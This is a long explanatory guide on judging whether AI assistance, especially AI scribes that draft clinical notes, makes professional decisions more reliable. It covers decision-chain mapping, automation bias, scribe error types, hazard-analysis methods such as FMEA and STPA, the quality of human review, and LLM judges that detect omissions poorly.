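# How to judge whether AI assistance makes professional decisions more or less reliable

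## Decision chains and what makes a decision reliable

Many professionals now base decisions on text, scores or advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and are responsible for checking that material before they act on it. A family doctor signs a note that software wrote from a recording of the consultation. A radiologist reads a mammogram next to a program's suggested rating, and a lawyer files a brief with citations from a chatbot. Testing the software alone does not show whether it improves decisions, because that also depends on the people who use it.

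This section studies the decision chain, the sequence of steps, people and documents that leads from the original facts to a professional decision and its execution. When a patient with a cough goes home with antibiotics, the chain runs from what she told the doctor, through the examination, the note and the prescription, to the pharmacist who dispenses them. The chain includes source data, the evidence someone can check an output against, such as a recording, an image, a patient record or a cited judgment. An AI system adds a draft, which is its output before a person has accepted, edited or rejected it.

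Signing off on a draft only means accepting it, and a doctor can do that without reviewing it. The signature looks the same either way, so a rule that a clinician must sign every note does not establish that anyone checks the notes.

The comparison also needs a baseline, which is the same chain as it ran, or would run, without the AI. The baseline may contain errors too. In *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools for dentists, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) point out that dentists' own records are frequently incomplete or inaccurate. A fact missing from an AI-written note therefore counts against the AI only if the clinician would have included it without the AI.

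### What decision reliability measures

Decision reliability is how often the final decision is acceptable, with failures weighted by the harm they do. The US standards institute NIST uses general definitions from a 2022 international standard, which defines reliability as an item's ability to perform as required, without failure, over a given time and under given conditions. It defines accuracy as the closeness of a result to the true value. For decision reliability, the "item" is the entire decision chain, and only a bad final decision counts as a failure.

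A simple way to write this down is to give each of n decisions a value f, which is 1 if the decision is unacceptable and 0 if it is acceptable, and a harm weight w between 0 and 1. Then

R = 1 − (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ) / n

Suppose, with invented figures, that chain A produces five bad decisions in 100, of which one is dangerous (weight 1) and four each require somebody to make a phone call (weight 0.05). Its reliability is 1 − 1.2/100, or 0.988. Chain B produces three bad decisions in 100, all dangerous, so its reliability is only 0.97 even though it fails less often. This ranking depends on the weights, which are a judgement. If the small failures had a weight above 0.5, B would score higher. Anyone comparing two chains should therefore fix the weights before seeing the results.

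Evaluations often report a substitute for the reliability of the final decision, such as the AI's own accuracy, which NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* defines as how often an AI produces a correct output. Accuracy doesn't measure whether the reader corrects the wrong outputs or overrules some of the right ones. Medical-device regulators' guiding principles in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* emphasize how the human and the AI perform as a team, rather than the model in isolation.

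Agreement between raters is also a poor proxy for correctness. Two radiologists can agree on a scan and both be wrong, and if both saw the same AI suggestion first, their agreement may come from the suggestion. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) met a version of this problem in *One note in three*, their audit of three commercial products that draft clinical notes. Two clinicians checked separate samples of the errors that AI models had flagged and accepted nearly all of them as genuine, including some that the study's own strict procedure had thrown out. Fox and colleagues concede that they cannot tell from this result whether nearly all the flags were right or clinicians tend to accept the flags they are given to check.

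Hospitals have good reasons to care about time saved and user satisfaction, including burnout, but both measures can miss errors. A doctor who signs AI drafts without reading them will save the most time, and users can only mark a tool down for the errors they notice. In the studies that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, AI-written notes scored higher for organisation and readability than for accuracy, and averaged quality scores did not consistently track clinical safety.

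### Why a more accurate tool can leave decisions worse

Suppose a clinic's software makes an error in 10 of every 100 draft notes (these figures are invented too). The doctors distrust it, so they compare each draft with the transcript and correct 8 of the 10, and two wrong notes reach the record. The vendor then releases a version that makes an error in 5 of every 100 notes. After some weeks of clean drafts, the doctors begin to skim and correct only 1 of the 5. Four wrong notes now reach the record, twice as many as before, although the software makes half as many errors.

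The change was in how the doctors read. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output with less scrutiny than it needs, and researchers first described it in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, reproduces the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers two failures. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not detect it. The second term can be confusing because work on clinical notes uses "omission" for a defect in the document, where the draft leaves out a relevant fact from the source data.

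The example shows that the reversal can happen, but a clinic would have to measure its own reviewers to know whether it has happened there. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) treats it as known that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, making clinicians even less able to notice the failures that remain. That claim rests on earlier kinds of automation. Fluent AI-written text might make the bias stronger, but *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly.

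Even a careful radiologist who sees a faint shadow, and then learns that the AI has flagged the same scan, may treat the flag as an independent second opinion when both are reacting to the same shadow. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that extra information never worsens the decisions of an ideally rational person, but can worsen those of someone who counts overlapping evidence twice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) uses a similar model to show that a more capable AI can make the human-AI team less accurate. Both results are theoretical, and how often AI assistance worsens real professionals' decisions in this way has to be measured.

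Even when the user makes no errors of reasoning, the most accurate tool may not be the best choice. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) considers a user who can either accept a recommendation quickly or spend effort solving the case herself. A less accurate model can serve her better if more of its correct answers fall among the cases where she can safely skip the extra work. This result is about team utility, which falls as the user spends more effort, so it does not by itself show that more decisions come out wrong.

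### How an AI scribe produces a note

An AI scribe, or ambient scribe, is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the process as a pipeline in which each stage works on the previous stage's output. After the microphone turns sound into numbers, no later stage has access to the consultation itself. Some products also use the patient's existing record, but the conversation is the main input.

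The first stage is audio capture, where the typical error is missing information. If a doctor feels a lump but does not mention it aloud, the software has no record of it. The same is true of gestures and unspoken reasoning. *Beyond human ears* (2025) adds body language and visible signs of distress, which a human scribe in the room might have noticed. A reviewer who has only the recording cannot detect these omissions, because the recording lacks the same facts, and only someone who was present can supply them.

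Next, speech recognition turns the audio into a transcript. More than one sequence of words may fit the same sound, particularly when people talk fast or over each other, and the software picks one using the signal and statistical patterns from earlier data. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, divide the resulting errors into deletions, substitutions and additions. In an orthodontic example from O´Kane and colleagues, a dentist's instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day was transcribed as at least ten minutes. Speech recognition also often garbles or drops "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which can be a patient's yes or no to a question about symptoms.

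Drug names are a weak point. One note that Fox and colleagues examined listed cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet, instead of Cetraben, a cream for dry skin. This looks like a speech recognition error, though comparing the finished note with the consultation cannot show at which stage the name changed. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) identifies doses as the most consequential case, because software that has only the audio cannot check the drug or quantity against the packet.

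The software must also work out who said what. It groups stretches of speech by voice and assigns each group a role, such as clinician, patient or relative. An error at this step can change the meaning of correctly transcribed words. If the doctor's question "Any chest pain?" is attributed to the patient, it can become a reported symptom. In interviews for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), clinicians described a draft that gave a spouse's transplant status to the patient, and another that included a chemotherapy order because a nurse had come into the room to discuss someone else. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) found similar confusion between patients and their caregivers in feedback users sent through a scribe app. The task gets harder as more people are present. Jaiswal and colleagues note that family members in India routinely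 speak on the patient's behalf.

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, then writes the draft. It builds the text step by step by choosing likely continuations, guided by the transcript and instructions about format. A common format is SOAP: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the clinician finds), assessment and plan. Unlike transcription, which should capture everything, writing a note requires leaving out what doesn't matter.

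That makes omission a natural failure at this stage. In one consultation in the audit by Fox and colleagues, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note included the advice that followed but not the diagnosis, so the plan had no stated reason. Omissions are also hard to spot because the reviewer has to think of something that is not on the page.

The opposite failure is fabrication, often called hallucination, in which the draft states something the source data do not support. The audit's clearest case is a telephone consultation in which the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The draft still included a physical-examination section describing the rash. In a different consultation, about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the draft listed a definite allergy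 to aspirin.

Many fabrications start from something someone actually said. In one case, an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) still had to be arranged with reception, but the note recorded it as performed that day. In another, a clinician suggested a thumb splint and immediately withdrew the suggestion, but the note recorded the splint as applied. Fox and colleagues classify the ECG error as "wrong output" rather than "addition", and found no category for the splint error in the published classifications. Both notes describe care that the recording of the consultation does not support, so both count as fabrications in the broad sense. How broadly a study defines fabrication will affect any count it reports.

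A clinician then edits the draft. She can remove all of these errors at this stage, but she can also add new ones. She may delete a true statement about something she has forgotten, or fill a gap from a faulty memory. If the scribe does not connect to the record system, she has to copy and paste, and NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that this can introduce errors and that disconnected documentation can lead to incorrect patient notes. As Kuhn puts it, "fluency is not evidence of fidelity", and editing is harder because a language model produces smooth sentences whether or not their content is right.

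When the clinician signs the draft, it becomes part of the record and the clinician becomes answerable for it. The typical failure at this step is signing without review, which puts every remaining error into the record. NHS England tells users to check every note, within a timeframe that allows for "a meaningful review". Its guidance also allows the recording and transcript to be deleted after sign-off, unless the organisation needs them to monitor the tool. An error missed at sign-off may therefore stay in the record after the evidence that could have exposed it is gone.

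Other people then use what the clinician signed. Jaiswal and colleagues list prescriptions, billing, insurance and later clinical decisions among the uses. One recording can yield a note, a referral letter and a letter to the patient, and some products also extract clinical codes or suggest follow-up tasks. An error can therefore spread into several documents, and correcting the note leaves the letters wrong. The error can also become more credible, because a colleague who reads an examination finding will assume a doctor saw it. The false aspirin allergy would cause harm if a hospital doctor who never heard the original conversation withheld aspirin from a patient with a suspected heart attack.

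## Mapping the steps of a decision before and after AI

To find out who could have stopped an error such as the false aspirin allergy, an evaluator needs a map of the decision chain that lists the steps in order and gives the same kinds of facts about each. The evaluator maps both the baseline chain and the chain with AI, then compares the two maps.

### What to record at each step

The evaluator first picks one decision and defines where its steps start and end. "Clinical documentation" is too broad to map, but "which antibiotic, if any, a patient with a sore throat gets" is manageable. The map should begin where the facts first appear, usually with what the patient says or the clinician finds. It should end when somebody carries out the decision, so that it includes everyone who acts on the note after the doctor signs it.

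Each step then gets eight entries:

- The actor, meaning one role or one piece of software. "The team reviews the note" is a poor entry because it can mean that nobody does.
- The input, meaning what the actor really has at that moment. A transcript that takes six clicks to open may not belong here.
- The output that the actor passes on.
- What the actor checks. "Compares each dose with the transcript" is a check, while "reviews the note" could be anything. At many steps the honest entry is "nothing".
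- The source for that check. A doctor who rereads a draft to see whether it sounds right is using her memory as the source, even if a recording exists.
- The time available, and whether the actor has to do something else at the same time.
- The authority to stop or change the outcome. A receptionist may notice a strange drug name and have no way to hold the prescription.
- Who relies on the result, and for what.

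The entries for source, time and authority matter most when a procedure promises that a professional will make the final decision. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) points out that having a nurse at the end of a workflow does not prove that the review was informed, timely, independent or able to control the risk. None of the 28 reports it reviewed tested what happens after an AI error, such as who answers for it and how the patient gets redress.

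### Comparing the two maps

The evaluator compares the two maps and determines whether each check in the baseline chain is still present in the chain with AI, has moved to another person or source, or has disappeared. The evaluator also marks steps that exist only because of the AI, such as correcting the draft or pasting it into the record.

The easiest checks to lose are the ones nobody listed as checks. A doctor who writes a note from scratch has to recall the visit, and in doing so she may realise that she forgot to ask about other medicines. No procedure names this as a safety measure, because it happens as part of writing the note. When software writes the note, the doctor may still read every word, but she starts from the software's text rather than her memory of the visit. A careless map would show "doctor writes note" before AI and "software writes note, doctor signs" after, so the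 only visible difference would be the time saved.

It is not known how much protection recall gives. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) argues that clinicians turn their observations into a coherent assessment by writing the note, so accepting a ready-made note could weaken their reasoning as well as the document. Ekstrom presents this as a plausible risk that needs testing. None of the six published scribe evaluations in the article compared how well AI and human notes preserved the patient's story, or tracked effects on clinical reasoning over time.

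*The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a pilot in English general practices and hospitals. The scribe's notes were sometimes generic and had less of the personal tone and context that help a clinician remember a patient. These findings come from interviews and observation, so they cannot show how many errors followed.

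The AI can also add checks. Cresswell and colleagues found that automated note-taking often improved the interaction with the patient, and that clinicians had to change how they spoke so that the software captured their reasoning. A doctor who says her reasoning aloud also gives the patient a chance to correct it. An evaluator who looks only for lost checks would miss this and judge the AI too harshly.

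### Why written procedure is not enough

A written procedure describes how an organisation intends people to work, but they often work differently. When the English pilot began, many clinicians were already using separate scribe tools informally and copying the output into the record by hand. An evaluator who mapped the baseline from official documents would have missed both the tools and the copying, and compared the new scribe with a process that many clinicians no longer followed.

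Cresswell and colleagues interviewed 45 people and spent 16 hours observing consultations, visiting most sites both before and after the scribe arrived. Typically, the clinician asked for consent, started the recording, mostly stopped typing, and reviewed the output afterwards. Some clinicians stopped the recording when the patient left, while others paused it only to ask the next patient for consent. These choices determine what the software records, so the map should include who starts and stops the recording.

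Staff know a lot about their own work. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, asked two hospital teams to map how their wards prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. A researcher then shadowed pharmacists for two weeks and watched nurses and ward rounds, and found the same main steps the teams had listed, though the teams' maps were more detailed. But this was a familiar process, and staff who have used an AI scribe for a month have much less experience to draw on. People are also unlikely to mention things they do without noticing, such as recalling the visit.

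It is best to map the steps from several sources. Annett (2003), in *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, recommends direct observation, walk-throughs, expert interviews, manuals, performance records and accident data, and tells analysts to ask what might happen as well as what should happen. Online complaints can suggest further questions. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (2026), which draws on Reddit discussions, links persistent errors to how clinics configure a scribe and whether they clearly explain what review involves. Nobody can verify those posts, so they are a reason to examine configuration and review, but not evidence of how often either fails.

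The evaluator should observe the baseline before the AI is introduced, because afterwards they can only rely on people's memory of the old routine. Doctors may review drafts more carefully while somebody is watching, so the times in the map are worth comparing with the software's logs.

### A worked example: the missing penicillin allergy

In this invented case, Dr Ahmed telephones a patient with a sore throat on Monday. The patient, who has recently joined the practice, mentions that penicillin once made her face swell. Dr Ahmed decides that she needs no antibiotic yet. On Thursday the patient leaves a message that she feels worse, and Dr Brown, who has never spoken to her, prescribes from Monday's note. The practice's prescribing software gives a warning only if the allergy is on the record's separate allergy list.

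In the chain without AI, Dr Ahmed writes the note herself, remembers the allergy and adds it to the list. In the chain with AI, the scribe's draft describes the sore throat and the advice correctly but omits the allergy. The table combines the two maps because they share the call, prescribing and dispensing steps.

| | Monday's call (both chains) | Writing the note (baseline only) | Drafting the note (AI only) | Review and sign-off (AI only) | Prescribing on Thursday (both chains) | Dispensing (both chains) |
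|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Dr Ahmed | Dr Ahmed | AI scribe | Dr Ahmed | Dr Brown | Pharmacist |
| Input | Patient's account, including the allergy | Memory of the call | Audio of the call | Draft; transcript behind a link | Monday's note, allergy list, patient's message | Prescription, pharmacy record |
| Output | Advice to wait | Note and allergy list, both with the allergy | Draft without the allergy | Signed note without the allergy; list still empty | Baseline: another antibiotic. AI: a penicillin | The prescribed medicine |
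| What the actor checks | Symptoms and their severity | Whether anything from the call is missing | Nothing | Whether the draft reads correctly | Whether the record contains an allergy | Dose and known allergies |
| Source for the check | The patient | Memory, starting from the call | None | Memory, starting from the draft | Note and allergy list | Pharmacy record; the patient, if the pharmacist asks |
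| Time available | 10 minutes | 3 minutes, right after the call | Seconds | 30 seconds, at the end of the clinic | 2 minutes, between appointments | A few minutes |
| Authority | Can change the plan | Can write or change anything | None | Can edit or reject the draft | Can choose the drug or call the patient | Can refuse to dispense or call the practice |
| Who relies on the result | Patient | Dr Brown and later readers | Dr Ahmed | Dr Brown and later readers | Pharmacist and patient | Patient |

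The important difference is in the source row. In the baseline chain, Dr Ahmed starts from the call and asks herself what belongs in the note. With AI, she starts from a draft in which every sentence is true but the allergy is missing. It is still in the audio, and probably in the transcript, but nobody uses either as a source.

Both chains include two more checks, one by Dr Brown and one by the pharmacist. But Dr Brown's check only works if Dr Ahmed has recorded the allergy, and the pharmacist won't know about it unless someone has told the pharmacy. The only late check that doesn't depend on the record is asking the patient, which the pharmacist may or may not do.

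The baseline could also have failed, since Dr Ahmed might have forgotten the allergy by the time she wrote the note. The map shows only where she had a chance to remember it. The practice could also use the map to find changes to test, such as requiring Dr Brown to ask about allergies before prescribing. Another is adding an allergy heading to the scribe's template, so that a missing allergy leaves a visible blank. The heading would backfire if the software filled the blank with "no known allergies".

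### Hierarchical task analysis

The evaluator can build such a map just by asking questions, but established techniques make the search more systematic. One of these, hierarchical task analysis, breaks a task into goals and subgoals. Annett, one of its originators, traces it to the 1960s, when steel and petrochemical plants needed a better way to train their operators. The analysis begins with goals because people can reach the same goal in different ways, and a list of actions alone does not show what the actions are for.

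The basic unit is an operation, which has a goal, an input that triggers it, an action, and feedback that shows the person the goal has been reached. A plan gives the order of the operations. It can be a fixed sequence, a choice that depends on the circumstances, or a rule that two operations run at the same time, as when a doctor listens while typing.

In the penicillin case, one subgoal is that the next prescriber knows about the allergy. In the baseline chain, the patient's remark is the input, adding the allergy to the list is the action, and the new entry on the screen is the feedback. With AI, nobody is clearly responsible for this subgoal, because the software's task is to summarise the conversation and Dr Ahmed's is to approve the summary. She gets no feedback when the allergy is missing, because a note without it looks complete. A list of activities would not show these changes,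 because it would describe both chains as "complete the note".

An analyst could go on dividing goals forever, so Annett gives a rule for stopping. If p is the probability that an operation fails and c is the severity of the consequences, the analyst stops when p × c is acceptably low. Annett admits that both numbers are often estimates, but the rule still helps the analyst decide where to add detail. For example, recording allergies deserves far more detail than the greeting at the start of the call.

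*Hierarchical task analysis* (Stanton, 2006) lists allocation of function, or deciding what people and machines should each do, among the technique's uses. *Applying hierarchical task analysis to medication administration errors* (Lane, Stanton and Harrison, 2006) applies the technique to hospital medicines, where errors can arise at any stage from prescribing to monitoring, although the nurse often gets the blame.

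The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality is less enthusiastic about the technique. Its short guide, *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, calls it mainly descriptive, warns that it can take a lot of time and labour, and adds that it does not usually lead directly to a design solution. Annett would object to "descriptive", because he sees the whole purpose of the analysis as finding sources of error and proposing remedies. How useful the analysis is depends largely on whether the analyst keeps asking how each operation could fail.

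### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) requires a team to address that question. The team, drawn from several professions, maps the process and lists the ways each step could fail, with causes and effects. It then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. Many teams multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number of up to 1,000 and deal with the highest-scoring failures first.

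For an AI scribe, the detection score is the most useful part, because to assign it the team must ask who would notice that the allergy was missing. Multiplying the scores is much harder to defend. Shebl and colleagues explain that the scores are ordinal, which means they rank failures without measuring how far apart they are, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad.

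Their own figures show how multiplying the scores can rank a milder failure above a more dangerous one. One failure scores 3 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detection, and another scores 8, 3 and 8, so both products are 192. If each failure becomes one point more severe, the products become 4 × 8 × 8 = 256 and 9 × 3 × 8 = 216. If the first failure were "draft gets the length of the illness wrong" and the second were "draft omits an allergy", a team using these products to set priorities would work on the length of the illness first.

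The ranking can also depend on how the team numbers its grades. A failure with scores of 10, 2 and 5 (product 100) ranks below a milder one with scores of 4, 6 and 5 (product 120). If the team had labelled its top severity grade 20 instead of 10, the grades would still be in the same order, but the severe failure would have a product of 200 and rank above the milder one.

There is also no common cut-off for high risk. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods* (2025), a review of hospital care for children and adolescents, includes studies with thresholds of 65, 150 and 212.5, and the one that used 65 scored severity only from 1 to 5. The multiplication is still used, for instance in *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* (2025).

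A team can avoid the problem by keeping the three scores separate and looking at every severe failure, whatever its other scores. Multiplication makes sense once the team has measured frequencies and detection rates and agreed on harm weights.

FMEA also depends on what the team thinks of. Shebl and colleagues compared the two teams' lists with 22 incidents that hospital staff had reported. Nine were of kinds that neither team had listed, and seven of those were omitted doses. A consultant who looked at the lists afterwards noticed that allergy checks were missing too. These numbers are small, and only three of the 56 outside professionals the researchers contacted sent comments. Still, the findings are worrying for anyone who plans to use FMEA on a scribe, because omissions seem to be as easy to overlook in a planning meeting as in a note.

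### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the idea that harm can occur even when no component has failed. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe a car rental company in Washington state whose anti-theft devices disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices, working as designed, disabled them. The ferries came to a standstill until tow trucks had removed the cars.

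*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps. The analyst defines the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, models the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, and works out how each could occur. In the penicillin case, the loss is a serious allergic reaction, and the hazard is that the patient gets a drug she is allergic to.

A control structure is a diagram of who directs what, and what information comes back. Each controller, a person or a program, acts on a process based on a picture of the process's current state, and feedback keeps that picture up to date. Dr Brown controls the patient's treatment through the prescription, but his only feedback about allergies is the record that Dr Ahmed signed. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the diagram can be enough to show that a controller lacks the feedback needed to act safely.

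An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types, and the penicillin case has an example of each:

- A controller does not provide a necessary action: Dr Ahmed does not add the allergy to the list when the patient has reported one.
- A controller provides an action that is unsafe in the context: Dr Brown prescribes a penicillin when the patient is allergic to it.
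- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order: Dr Ahmed signs the note before she has compared it with the transcript.
- A continuous action stops too soon or goes on too long: Dr Ahmed stops recording before the patient has finished speaking.

The context has to describe what is actually true. "Dr Brown prescribes a penicillin when he wrongly thinks it is safe" mixes the unsafe action with its cause. The cause belongs in the last step, where the analyst writes loss scenarios. In one scenario, the scribe's template has no place for allergies, so the software produces the note that the practice specified, without them. Dr Ahmed reads the note and finds nothing false, Dr Brown checks the record as the procedure requires, and the patient gets the penicillin even though everyone followed the rules.

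STPA is a worst-case method. The analyst keeps Dr Brown's prescription on the list even though the pharmacist might catch it, because safeguards can fail. This protects against complacency, but the resulting list of possible failures doesn't show how common they are.

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods such as FMEA found, and more, at lower cost. They advocate the method, and their handbook deliberately omits references to other work, so readers cannot check the claim from the handbook alone.

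The method suits decisions that people and software share. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* applies it to AI-supported diagnosis, where either the clinician or the AI can take the unsafe action, and includes automation bias among the possible causes. In *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, a hospital team using STPA on a new radiotherapy system first drew ordinary process maps of each major stage, then refined them into a control structure. The team began before the hospital had treated anyone with the system and continued through the first year of treatments to use what staff had learned. A clinic with a new AI scribe could also start with a plain map, then use STPA only for the steps where a mistake could seriously hurt someone.

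## Who reviews the AI's output, and against what source

The errors a reviewer can find depend largely on what they compare the draft with. In the penicillin example, Dr Ahmed reads the whole draft but misses the allergy because she never compares the draft with the call.

### What each source can reveal

A reviewer can compare a draft with the original source, an independent second source, or her memory, or she can read the draft alone. The table lists the errors she could find in each case if she checked perfectly.

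| What she compares the draft with | Errors she can find | Errors she cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| The original source, such as the recording | Fabrications, omissions and altered details | Facts missing from the source, and false statements in it |
| An independent second source, such as the pharmacy's record | Conflicts between the two, including mistakes the patient made when speaking | Errors about anything the second source does not cover, such as a new symptom |
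| Her memory of the visit | Errors about anything she remembers, including things nobody said aloud | Errors about anything she has forgotten or misremembers |
| Nothing except the draft | Contradictions, impossible values and visible gaps | Plausible fabrications, and omissions that leave no gap |

For an AI scribe, the original source is the recording. The transcript is a weaker substitute because software wrote it too. If the speech recognition wrote "cetirizine" when the doctor said "Cetraben", the note will match the transcript, and a reviewer can catch the error only by listening to the audio. If the patient gives the wrong dose, checking the audio won't catch the mistake, because an accurate note will repeat what the patient said.

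A second source can reveal that kind of mistake. If the patient says her tablets are 50 mg and the pharmacy's record lists 5 mg, the doctor knows one is wrong, though not which. The second source has to be independent of the draft. A referral letter that the same scribe wrote from the same recording may well repeat the note's errors, so their agreement proves little.

Memory is often the only source for facts that nobody said aloud. But memory fades, and a colleague who was not at the visit has no memory of it. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a 16-week trial of an AI scribe in Australian outpatient clinics. One doctor described finding a surprising passage in a draft: "I don't know whether it actually happened or not happened". The doctor could not recall the whole consultation and was trusting the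 text.

A doctor who reads only the draft can judge only whether it is plausible. She may notice a tenfold overdose, or a physical examination recorded in the note of a telephone call. She may also notice some omissions, as in the gastroenteritis note that gave advice without a diagnosis. But she can't tell a measured blood pressure from one the software invented if both are normal.

### Why finding an omission requires going back to the source

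Let S be the set of relevant facts in the source and D the set of statements in the draft. Then

Fabrications = D − S (statements in the draft without support in the source)

Omissions = S − D (relevant facts in the source that are missing from the draft)

To find fabrications, the reviewer goes through the draft and looks up each statement in the source. To find omissions, she has to go through the source, decide which facts are relevant, and look for each one in the draft.

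Links from sentences in the note to the matching passages in the transcript let a doctor check each sentence in seconds. This helps her find fabrications but not omissions, since a missing sentence has no link. Software could instead highlight the parts of the transcript that the note doesn't use, but much of that would be small talk, and the doctor would still have to pick out the allergy.

### How to tell real review from nominal review

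Five questions help to tell whether a required review is real:

- **Can she open the source while she reviews?** A recording that only the vendor can retrieve doesn't count.
- **Is she competent to recognise the error?** A locum may not know that a drug is unusual for this patient, and someone representing himself in court may not know how to look up a case.
- **Does she have time?** Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed UK general practitioners (GPs), and 92 of the 141 who used a scribe saw 26 or more patients a day. If each consultation lasted ten minutes, replaying 26 recordings would take more than four hours.
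- **Can she reject the draft?** She needs to be able to write her own note, or delay signing, without a penalty that makes this unrealistic.
- **Does the review leave a trace of what she checked?** An edit log shows only what she changed. A draft without edits may have been correct, or the doctor may not have read it.

The trace matters because the other conditions make a review possible but don't show that it happened. If the software logs that a doctor opened the transcript at the medication discussion before she signed, an evaluator has some evidence that she checked it. The log can't show how carefully she read, and staff may start clicking through transcripts just to create a record.

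### What clinicians do in practice

In an August 2025 survey by Blease and colleagues, 32% of the 141 scribe users said they found errors often or always, and 57% said they corrected errors often or almost always. The errors were insignificant to moderate according to 86% of users, and significant to critical according to 14%. Users reported more errors when several people were in the room, the patient had a complex history, or the patient's first language was not English.

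Many GPs, then, read their drafts and change them. The survey cannot show how many errors they missed, because doctors can only report errors they noticed. It had questions about errors and corrections, but none about what the GPs compared the drafts with. They probably do not replay many recordings, and a typical review may rely on memory or on the draft alone, but this is a guess based on the 80% who said the scribe reduced their documentation time. The respondents were also volunteers on an online platform, and most used the same product.

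*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports interviews with 30 clinicians at one Californian health system, most of whom had used the scribe in more than 50 visits. Some of their edits repaired omissions. One clinician usually added "pertinent negatives", symptoms the patient denied having that help rule out a diagnosis. Other edits restored uncertainty where the draft had turned a spoken "possibly" into a definite diagnosis. Both kinds of edit require the clinician to remember the conversation or look it up.

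But many edits had other purposes. Of the 30 clinicians, 17 mentioned protecting the record's accuracy, 26 mentioned making notes more professional or quicker to read, and 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary requirements. Some added details that insurers require before approving an operation. The number of edits is therefore a poor measure of how many errors reviewers catch.

This measure can easily mislead. In the Australian trial, a figure of 58% came from a measure of shared wording between drafts and final notes in 21 pairs, but Memon and colleagues' abstract describes it as the share of scribe outputs that clinicians accepted without modification. The figure doesn't mean that 58% of notes went into the record unchanged, and it doesn't show whether anyone checked the wording that stayed. One doctor in the trial worried that colleagues would stop checking once they got used to the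 tool, and another said that double-checking could take as long as writing the note.

*Clinicians’ rationale* recommends a standard checklist of what clinicians should verify and how. For omissions, a useful checklist would name the facts to look for in the source, such as allergies, changed medicines and promised follow-up. An instruction like "Check the note for completeness" doesn't tell the doctor which facts to look for.

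### Whether to keep the recording

NHS England already allows deletion after sign-off, and Blease and colleagues report that in 2025 it promised further guidance to ensure automatic deletion of patient data from scribes. There are good reasons to delete recordings, since they capture things that neither the patient nor the doctor would want in the record, and a leak could do serious harm.

But if Dr Ahmed's practice deletes Monday's call when she signs the note, Dr Brown can't go back to it on Thursday, and nobody auditing the notes later can find the omission.

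A clinic could keep recordings for a few weeks, which would cover the period when many notes are first used. It could also keep a small random sample for longer, with the patients' consent, and have somebody compare those recordings with the signed notes. The second option intrudes less on patients' privacy and lets the clinic measure omissions, but it helps Dr Brown only if his patient is in the sample.

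### AI systems as reviewers

If doctors lack the time to check a draft against the transcript, a separate large language model, called an LLM judge, could read both and flag problems for them. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether such judges can find omissions. The same team carried out the scribe audit and already uses one of the tested judges in its own production evaluations.

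To get notes with known errors, the researchers listed the facts in each transcript, repaired the clinicians' notes to match, and made copies with one planted error each. They could not treat the original notes as correct because their audit of 98 of them found a material discrepancy with the transcript in every one. The main test used 293 copies with a fact removed, 202 with something added or altered, and 112 repaired notes with no planted error.

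One measure was how often a judge gave the flawed copy a lower score than the correct version, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. Eight judge designs achieved 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

In a clinic, the judge has to assess each note without a correct version to compare it with. The design that scored 0.63 flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the notes without one, a difference small enough to be noise. Telling the judges to look for missing information made some of them flag far more notes, including more of the complete ones.

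Fox and colleagues think the problem is that "is anything missing?" gives the model no text to examine. Their remedy is to check the transcript one fact at a time. A model first lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and grades the importance of each. It then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is absent. This caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that told the model to follow a similar procedure, with room to reason, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost per note.

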